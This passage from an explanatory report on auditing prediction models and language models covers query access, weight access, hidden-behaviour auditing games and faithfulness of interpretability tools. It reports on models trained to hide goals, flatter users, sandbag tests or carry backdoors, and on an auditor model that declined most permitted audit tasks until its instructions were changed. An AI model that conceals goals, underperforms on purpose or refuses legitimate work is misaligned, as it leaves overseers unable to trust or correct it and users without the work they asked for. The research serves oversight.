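A 2018 article in *Science Advances* reported that a model with only two inputs had "virtually equal predictive accuracy" to COMPAS. The company equivant objected that the researchers had probably developed and tested the model on the same sample, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. That risk is minor for a two-input formula fitted to thousands of people, because the formula has so few weights to adjust. The company's call for a test on a separate population is more reasonable, since a formula that works in Broward County may not work elsewhere. The company also argued that the result favored COMPAS because it confirmed that the score predicts about as well as the accepted standard for such tools, an AUROC of 0.70. Tan and colleagues'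 additive outcome model reached 0.74 using only the inputs in ProPublica's file.

These results are evidence that courts could replace COMPAS without losing accuracy, but they don't show how COMPAS works. In ProPublica's table of 7,214 defendants, dividing the scores into low and higher risk gave the right prediction for 65%. Another model with the same accuracy could agree with COMPAS on anywhere from 30% to 100% of defendants. The CORELS rule treats sex in the opposite way from what the reconstructions suggest. Among 19-year-olds with no record, it predicts arrest for men but not for women, while ProPublica found that women were 19% more likely than comparable men to get a medium or high general score.

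### Who can see the formula

Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its risk variables, logic and scoring processes. Defendants don't have that access. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after the parole board had turned him down. He couldn't show that the mistake had changed his score, because he didn't know the formula.

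By March 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, the company was trying to make its model public under a patent. Publishing the version that Broward County used in 2013 and 2014 would show whether race was an input and whether the age curve is right. But recalculating a defendant's general score would still require their answers to the 22 missing items.

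## Auditing through queries, and what access to the inside adds

Researchers who studied COMPAS had to reconstruct it from other people's scores, with 22 answers missing. With query access, they could have filled in the questionnaire for an invented defendant, changed one answer at a time and compared the scores. Auditors disagree about whether someone with query access also needs to see inside the model. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that queries are enough for models with a couple of dozen numerical inputs. The case for more access is much stronger for language models.

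### A blinded test with planted flaws

The 32 stroke models used to compare surrogates were part of a larger test. Liu and Yang planted faults in prediction models to see whether a language model could find the faults through queries alone.

They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which describe each patient by 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. On the 11,749 patients who joined earliest, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. They did this for two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, which gave eight clean models. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in each copy:

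| Flaw | Change to the log-odds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | women who have lost half their field of vision |
| Reversed risk factor | an established effect changes sign | an irregular heartbeat lowers the risk of death |
| Implausible step | +1 or −1 above a cut-off | the risk of death drops above a blood pressure of 179 |

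To reverse a risk factor, they subtracted twice its effect:

```
f′(x) = f(x) − 2 × ( f(x) − f(x without the risk factor) )
```

If an irregular heartbeat adds 0.6 to a patient's log-odds in the clean model, the flawed copy subtracts 1.2 from that patient's total, so the heartbeat now lowers the log-odds by 0.6.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. Its only tool was a calculator that ran short programs and returned the audited model's log-odds for any patients the auditor invented. The auditor could not see weights, files or patient records. The prompt named the three kinds of problem the auditor could report but didn't mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first audit, and a program applied them. Each model went through three separate audits, and a typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 uses of the calculator.

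Astra also had to write a surrogate for each model. Its long formulas, typically with 128 terms, were usually closer copies than the analyst's shorter ones. The logistic regressions were the easiest to copy, with a mean R² of 0.995, and the neural networks the hardest, at 0.941. Formulas this long are hardly transparent by Lipton's strict test. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not understand one at a glance, and see them as descriptions that others can test.

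### The planted flaws and the rest of the list

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. That effect was only 0.29 in the clean model, while the other reversed effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, they amount to only 24 independent cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

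A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, also using only queries. It searched groups of patients defined by up to three conditions, looked for large steps in each continuous input, and checked the direction of ten established risk factors. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it the list of risk factors, while Astra had to design its own search and supply the medical knowledge. But Astra's prompt named the kinds of problem, so the experiment doesn't show what Astra would find without being told what to look for, which is when a general auditor would be most useful.

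Astra also reported many other problems, 1,132 in all. A program could check 1,089 of them against the audited model, and 60% failed:

| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Failed: present on average, but smaller than the check required | 412 |
| Failed: true only for some patients | 79 |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 |

A reported step or subgroup passed only if it changed the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average. Most failures were real features that fell below this threshold. Nearly all were small steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose outputs change in steps by design. Their median size was 0.15, which changes the odds by about 16%. Astra described these models correctly, but few reviewers would want to fix a step that small. Liu and Yang sorted the failures into these groups only after seeing the results, and they set no minimum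 size for counting a feature as real, so the 412 include some steps close to zero.

In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list. This ranking is less useful to a real auditor, who doesn't know whether the model has a serious flaw. On the clean models, 21 of 24 audits also listed at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the check in only 6 audits, and in 11 it was not in the model at all. Liu and Yang therefore suggest having a program check every report by querying the model again before a person reads the list.

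### Surprising patterns that rarely held up

A model trained on thousands of patients might have learned something that doctors don't know. Liu and Yang asked Astra to list every relationship in the models that it found unexpected, then tested them on patients who joined the trial later. They counted a relationship as confirmed if, after adjustment for all 25 inputs, it had the predicted direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

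They compared Astra's list with three others: the strongest patterns that a regression program found in the patient data, the strongest interactions inside the clean models, and random pairs of inputs. They also evaluated each list after removing the relationships that failed the same test on the training patients.

| Source | Proposed | Held in later patients | Held, among those that passed on training patients |
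|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Regression program | 101 | 28% | 30% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 23% |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 12% |

Astra's list did less than twice as well as random pairs. The regression program had an advantage because its list was shorter and contained only its best candidates, and the difference disappeared once both lists had passed the check on the training patients. Even then, Astra added little, because the regression program had already found 16 of the 19 Astra relationships that held, counting each relationship once per outcome.

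Astra's surrogates were faithful, so it most likely gave correct descriptions of patterns that the models had learned from noise. Its estimates of which relationships would hold were only weakly predictive. Anyone who wants to learn about strokes from such an audit still has to test the findings on patients.

### Weights without a calculator, and a calculator without weights

For the two clean neural networks, Liu and Yang also ran audits in which the calculator contained the weights. The surrogates' mean R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. Their companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), examined this much more closely. Earlier demonstrations had combined seeing a network's weights with being able to run calculations, and the study aimed to separate the two.

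They simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage and trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict death within a month. Most networks had 20 inputs, ten of which were laboratory values with no medical meaning, so that Astra could not guess their effects from medical knowledge. In some networks, one of these values raised the risk once it passed a threshold:

```
addition to the log-odds = 0.9 × max(value − 6, 0)
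```

In others, the risk rose only if two laboratory values were both high. Astra recovered a relationship if its surrogate showed the effect in the right direction and with at least half the strength it had in the network. The table gives the number of successful runs in the weights-only condition under the standard instructions.

| Weights in the network | Weights only, no calculator | Calculator with weights | Calculator with queries only |
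|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without a calculator, Astra could read small networks but became unreliable on larger ones. In the failed runs, it wrote that it couldn't carry out its planned calculation. Instead, it worked out the network's slope around one typical patient and used it to describe the whole network. The slope was correct, but a local surrogate is often inaccurate elsewhere. With a calculator, the size of the network no longer mattered, and neither did the weights. Astra also raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted.

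A second experiment was closer to a real audit. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network underestimated this group's log-odds by 1.6. With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without, and placed its boundaries almost exactly. A search script found the group in under a second but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. In six runs on a network trained on complete records, Astra raised one false alarm, in a run where it had the weights.

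Liu and Yang's wording of the request mattered more than the weights did. Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when it had no calculator and was told only to answer the user's request. It argued, for example, that nobody can call a group's predicted risk too low without a standard for comparison. An auditor that reports no problems may therefore not have attempted the audit. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling Astra to choose a reasonable standard and continue, it declined none of 24 tasks.

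Repair was the only task that required the weights, and Astra did worst on it. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the log-odds of the women farmers by 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. In its best attempts, which used the calculator, Astra raised the women's log-odds by nearly 1.5 but shifted other patients' by about 0.2 on average. A simple script did slightly better on both measures.

These networks were small and simulated, and the planted effects had simple forms. Liu and Yang also mention a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which queries did worse than reading the weights. In that study, the language model had no calculator and could make only a limited number of queries. Together, the studies suggest that an auditor of this kind of model should ask for plenty of queries before asking for the weights.

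### Inputs that nobody can search

Casper and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that query access is too little for a rigorous audit because there are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. Such audits can miss *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying fault. And if a company puts filters around its model, an outsider can't tell whether the model or a filter refused a request.

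The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of input. The stroke models have 25 inputs, which form 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three. A program can try several cut-offs for every pair and group in minutes. A language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word prompts, and most real prompts are longer.

The same contrast appears in the chance of missing a flaw altogether. If a flaw affects a share s of inputs, the chance that n random queries all miss it is

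```
(1 − s)ⁿ
```

The planted subgroups in the stroke models contained at least 6% of patients, so a random sample of 100 patients would miss such a group only about 0.2% of the time. If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, a random sample of a million prompts would miss it 99.9% of the time. Auditors of language models choose prompts much more cleverly than at random, but they cannot know how much of the space of possible prompts they have covered.

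An audit can also miss flaws in a model with few input variables. A stroke model could make errors only for 61-year-olds with a blood pressure of exactly 147, and a search over broad groups would miss them. The flaws in Liu and Yang's study were large and had simple forms, and most affected many patients.

Casper and colleagues describe several things an auditor can do with white-box access. The auditor can calculate *gradients*, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in the input or in the model's internal values. Gradients let the auditor work step by step towards an input that makes the model fail, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further on a few examples, which can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove.

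Casper and colleagues also give an example of evidence that queries can't provide. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Queries can turn up cases where it does, but finding none proves little. Showing that the values the model computes internally contain no trace of the user's politics would be better evidence that the model doesn't adapt to them. The researchers acknowledge that the tools for this are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

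A more recent experiment supports them on bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that shifts a concept inside a language model instead of rewording the input. The method often found substantial bias where an ordinary input-output test showed little. A different way of altering the inputs then confirmed the bias. Queries could therefore have exposed the problem, but only if the auditors had known which ones to try.

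### What the inside adds when the answer is known

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured the value of inside access with 720 small language models. They trained each model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden decision tree. Each tree used one to four of the ten facts in the input. They also trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully and some to give false explanations, but did not train the rest to explain.

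An investigator built from language models saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some cases it also had one more source of information. The table shows how often its predictions were right.

| Further information | Model learned no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
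| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

If the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as looking inside. Otherwise, gradients helped by three to five percentage points. Other methods of looking inside, including those that break a model's activity into features or trace its internal circuits, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these methods mostly detected which facts were in the input, whether or not the decision depended on them.

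They also proved a limit on how much any inside method can add:

```
gain in accuracy ≤ √( I / 2 )
```

I is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the method adds to what the auditor could already learn about the model's next output from past queries and the model's explanations. If the auditor can already predict every output, both I and the gain are zero.

This helps explain Liu and Yang's result. Their auditor could query the model as often as the time limits allowed, so access to the weights could add little. Zhong and colleagues' investigator had ten random examples and could not choose its own. With only three examples, the best gradient method's lead grew to about ten points in models without a truthful explanation, and the lead shrank as the number of examples rose. Better computation also helped. Without looking inside the model, a program that took a vote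 among decision trees consistent with the ten examples reached 77.1% on models with no explanation, achieving nearly half of the gradient method's gain. The program had the advantage of being built with the knowledge that the hidden rule was a tree.

### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and others try to discover it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model that they had trained to seek high scores from the system that graded it and to conceal this goal. The teams had different levels of access, and three of the four found the goal. With only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

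Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user, and had learned not to admit it. The investigator could always chat with the model. The researchers gave the investigator one extra tool at a time and counted how often at least one of its ten final guesses was right.

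| Extra tool | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | queries | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text | queries | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | queries | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator has begun | queries | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | inside | 22.3% |

In the three successful tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator rarely used them well.

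One hidden behaviour shows how these tools can help an investigator work out which inputs to try. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, since the investigator had no reason to claim to work there. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who said they were from Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

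Inside tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat, on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker training in concealment. But on models with the stronger training in concealment, inside tools lowered the success rate by three to four points on average. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool of either kind raised its success rate by more than about two points.

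AuditBench measures what one investigator could do with today's tools, so it doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. Sometimes an inside tool revealed the right clue and the investigator didn't follow it up. For example, one model wrote programs that gave the expected answers to tests without solving the problem. An inside tool showed features related to test formats, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. A stronger investigator might have made the connection.

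These queries also require more access than a company's customers usually get. To have the model continue raw text or write the user's message, the auditor needs control over the exact text that reaches the model, including the markers that separate speakers. An outsider with only a chat window would be left with the 35.5%. An auditor negotiating access to a language model should therefore ask for this control, which the company can give without handing over any weights.

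### Reading weights directly

If a language model could tell what another model does by reading its weights, auditors would not have to find the input that reveals a behavior. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could do this for small networks, for instance by naming the game a network had learned to play. They also reported that Astra could improve a larger model by editing a tiny fraction of its weights. Critics replied that the report mixed reading weights with running code, and Liu and Yang's companion study later tested that distinction.

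Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on reading alone. He gave it the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per classifier, as plain text and with no tools. Claude correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, but it gave the same answer for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food.

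Ahmed then changed the order of one CIFAR-10 network's outputs. Claude still worked out which outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order, so it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. Ahmed concludes that Claude did accurate arithmetic on parts of the network and filled in the meaning from memory. He ran most of his tests only once.

Special training may work better. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of very small networks, then tested it on backdoors, which it had never seen in training. Queries are weak at finding backdoors because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never set it off. For the simplest kind of backdoor, the model had an AUROC of 0.93. It flagged 94% of networks with a backdoor but also 20% of clean ones. If one network in a hundred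 had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the networks it flagged would be backdoored.

Kabra and colleagues also tried backdoors designed to leave fainter traces or to avoid the usual parts of the network. Across four kinds, their method's AUROC was 0.81. Simple statistical detectors matched or beat it on the kind of backdoor they suited, but sometimes did no better than chance on others. The networks had only about 2,000 weights, and Kabra and colleagues say that feeding all the weights into a language model becomes impractical beyond a few million, far fewer than commercial models have.

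### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies began to let outside assessors work on their premises. Casper and colleagues had suggested on-site work as a way to give auditors full access without letting a model leak, and compared it to the inspection of nuclear facilities. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company explained that it can't publish some safety-relevant information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that independent evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

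A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them, both during training and when the company itself uses them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

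Much of what these assessors examine goes beyond a model's outputs and weights, including how the company trains its models, what its internal tests measure and how staff use models before release. Casper and colleagues would call this outside-the-box access. Apollo Research had argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Some of the most serious risks can arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and even complete access to the finished model would come too late to prevent them.

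Giving assessors more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Apollo Research obtained a similar right from OpenAI, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can therefore find out how much of the evidence is missing, but they can't check it themselves.

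## Readable stand-ins for large language models

A small decision tree cannot copy a whole language model. A tree with 1,000 leaves can give at most 1,000 different outputs. A language model gives a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text, and almost any change to the text changes these probabilities. Small trees also suit language poorly because the meaning of each part of a text depends on many other parts, as it does in images.

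Small errors also add up, because a language model writes a reply one token at a time, adding each to the text before choosing the next. If a copy chose the same token as its target 90% of the time, independently at each step, it would reproduce a 20-token sentence only about 12% of the time.

Researchers who want a stand-in therefore have to settle for less than a short, complete copy. Some study a different language model whose weights are public. Others replace some of the original model's inner parts with readable ones, and still others train a model with far fewer connections. If the question concerns only one kind of decision, such as scoring job applicants, an ordinary formula may be enough.

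### An open model in place of a closed one

Most tools for studying the inside of a language model need its weights, and the companies behind the most widely used models keep theirs secret. Outside researchers often study small open models instead and hope their findings carry over to the closed ones. Unlike the surrogates in earlier sections, an open model isn't transparent, and nobody has fitted it to the closed model's outputs.

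*Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski and colleagues at Meta, measures how well such findings carry over between eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 questions, the researchers calculated every model's log-odds of answering "yes". They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds, and *attribution fidelity* is the squared correlation between their attributions. A score of 1 is perfect.

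Log-odds suit this purpose because an outsider can calculate them for some closed models. The companies don't reveal a model's internal state, but some return the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens:

```
log P(yes) = z · u(yes) − C
log P(no)  = z · u(no)  − C
log-odds   = z · ( u(yes) − u(no) )
```

z is the list of numbers the model has computed by its last layer, and u(yes) and u(no) are fixed lists for the two answers. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. C makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. An outsider can't work out C from a few tokens, but it cancels in the subtraction. The log-odds therefore measure the model's internal state along one direction. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models because they don't return log-probabilities.

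| What the researchers compared on BoolQ | Median agreement |
|---|---|
| Two models' log-odds | 0.718 |
| Two models' attributions for sentences | 0.451 |
| Two models' attributions for single words | 0.168 |
| Two open models' attention patterns | 0.904 |
| One model's attention with another model's attributions | 0.002 |

Agreement on sentences was well above the 0.175 for shuffled attributions, but far below the 0.913 or more that repeated measurements could reach. Agreement on single words was much weaker.

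*Attention* is the mechanism that carries information from one token to another, and people often take strong attention to a sentence as a sign that the sentence matters. The open models attended to much the same places in the text, but these patterns were almost useless for predicting which deletions would change another model's answer. An auditor could find nearly identical attention in two models and wrongly conclude that both rely on the same evidence. Deleting sentences is a better test of what affects a model's answer, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

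Part of the problem is the direction in which a model's internal state moves when the researchers delete a sentence. The states of different open models moved by similar distances, with a median agreement of 0.843. Agreement was much lower, at 0.201, on how closely this movement lined up with the direction that separates "yes" from "no".

The gap between predictions and attributions needs a qualification, because much of the agreement on predictions is simply agreement on the right answer. Suppose two models both have average log-odds of +2 when the answer is yes and −2 when it is no, and each adds its own independent variation with a variance of 1. If yes and no are equally common, their squared correlation across all questions is 0.64. Among questions with the same answer, it is zero. Chlenski and colleagues found a milder version of this effect:

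| BoolQ questions | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly disappears when the correct answer is held fixed, and it reverses among cases that both models get right. The reversal comes partly from selecting those cases, which keeps only log-odds on one side of zero and so leaves less variation for the models to agree on. The attribution scores stay between about 0.43 and 0.56, so the better conclusion is that the models agree moderately on causes and that the overall prediction score overstates how alike they are.

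An open model is also more useful for some prompts than for others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence gave the answer the strongest support, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for random guessing and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question or answer. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Selecting the prompts where the open model was most confident didn't help for any of the twelve pairs of models they tried.

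An auditor who can get log-odds from a closed model can find the influential sentences by deleting sentences from that model's prompts, without needing an open model. An open model is useful for questions about internal workings, but the auditor should first check that the two models respond alike to deletions on the prompts in question. All these results come from questions with a fixed set of answers and may not hold for free-form writing.

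### Readable features in place of unreadable layers

Anthropic's approach replaces only the parts of the target model that are hardest to read. A language model holds a list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the *multilayer perceptron* or MLP, then processes each token's list separately. MLPs are hard to read because a single unit, or neuron, often responds to many unrelated things.

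Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their stand-in as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record what enters and leaves each MLP.
2. Train a new network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to predict the outputs from the inputs. It has to do so through millions of units called *features*, only a few of which may be active for any one token.
3. Label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.
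4. Put the transcoder into the model in place of the MLPs and leave attention as it was. The result is the *replacement model*.

In symbols, with xₖ for the input to the MLP in layer k and yₘ for the output of the MLP in layer m:

```
features in layer k:          aₖ = threshold( Eₖ xₖ )
predicted output of layer m:  ŷₘ = D₁,ₘ a₁ + D₂,ₘ a₂ + ... + Dₘ,ₘ aₘ
training minimises:           Σ ‖ŷₘ − yₘ‖²  +  penalty for active features
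```

E and D are tables of learned weights, and the threshold sets weak activations to zero. The transcoder is called "cross-layer" because a feature in one layer, such as layer 2, can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. In the last line, the analyst applies the earlier general recipe for surrogates, disagreement plus a penalty for complexity, to the inside of the model instead of to its final outputs.

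The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and its error was 21.7%.

When the researchers ran the replacement for the 18-layer model by itself, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They made the test hard by using only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. On the task prompts in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a much newer model with 0.6 billion weights matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. The models and prompts differ, so the two figures don't show that replacement models have improved by that much.

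### Exact agreement on one prompt

A match of 50% is too low for explaining a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they add an *error term* equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention patterns and the numbers the model uses to rescale its lists at their values from the original run. This *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms guarantee it.

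Fixing these values also makes the explanation additive. The total input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms, and each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a weight. The researchers draw the contributions as a network called an *attribution graph*. For example, they asked the 18-layer model to finish the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote words with the right letter in the right position. These features lead to others that promote "DAG", the correct completion.

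A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The researchers therefore keep only the parts that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain about 20% less of the behaviour.

Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there without an explanation. Two scores measure how much of the graph avoids this. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. Suppose every node gets 90% of its input from tokens or features, and every path from prompt to output has three steps. The completeness score is then 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. In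 one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

The method explains very little on some prompts. When the researchers gave Claude a scrambled-letter request for password-stealing software, Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

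The graph also can't show why the model attended where it did, because attention is held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended and offered three lettered options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how Claude had worked out that 1945 was correct, because that step depended on attention. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that a circuit found in a replacement model may cover only part of the original mechanism.

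Later work has tried to narrow both gaps. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) presents a version of GPT-2, an older language model, with much sparser attention. In this version, 9 *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention, account for 90% of the model's behaviour on a copying task, compared with 61 in the original. But the additional training changes the model, so an auditor would still need to show that the original works in the same way.

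In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the reconstruction error. Their transcoder for Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, activates exactly 360 features per token, selecting the strongest across all layers instead of the ten strongest in each. More of these features are in the middle layers, which are the hardest to predict. On 100 prompts, the average completeness score was 0.902 and the replacement score was 0.617, compared with 0.894 and 0.577 for ten features per layer.

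The transcoder still left 27% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduces this share by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes they tried, halving the unexplained share would take roughly 76 times as many features.

### The same output by a different route

A replacement with no error could still calculate its outputs differently from the original. Researchers call a replacement *mechanistically faithful* if it uses the same steps as the original. This standard is stricter than matching outputs or attributions, and auditors need it when they want to know how a model reached an answer.

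Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example where the right answer is known. The target takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

```
|x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0)
```

A transcoder trained on random lists correctly learned these two terms for each position. Olah then made one list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that list, although the target treats every position separately and has memorised nothing. It did so because the penalty for active features is smaller for one special feature than for three ordinary ones. An auditor looking for memorised private data could make the serious mistake of attributing to the target something that only the transcoder had memorised.

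As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the target's *Jacobian* as well as its outputs. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy example, this removed the special feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

Cross-layer transcoders can also fail in another way. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer network with four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer computes whether both are true.

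The transcoder reproduced the network's output on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It had a first-layer feature for each of the four input combinations that make the answer "yes", and these features supplied the second layer's output directly. Someone reading the transcoder would therefore see a lookup table, although the network calculates the answer in two steps. The original network stopped working when the researchers cut the link between its two layers, which showed that it relied on the second step.

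The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. A feature that is already active in an early layer can contribute to later layers with little added penalty, while a new feature in a later layer increases the penalty. Lange and colleagues found signs of these shortcuts in real models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers in every layer. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits.

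Ameisen and colleagues chose the cross-layer design because it makes graphs easier to read. In one comparison, the average path had 2.3 steps, versus 3.7 with separate transcoders. Some of the removed steps are repetitions, such as a chain of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. But a reader can't tell from the shorter graph whether the missing steps were repetitions or reasoning. A high replacement score doesn't show this either, because it measures how much influence passes through features, whether or not those features follow the original model's steps.

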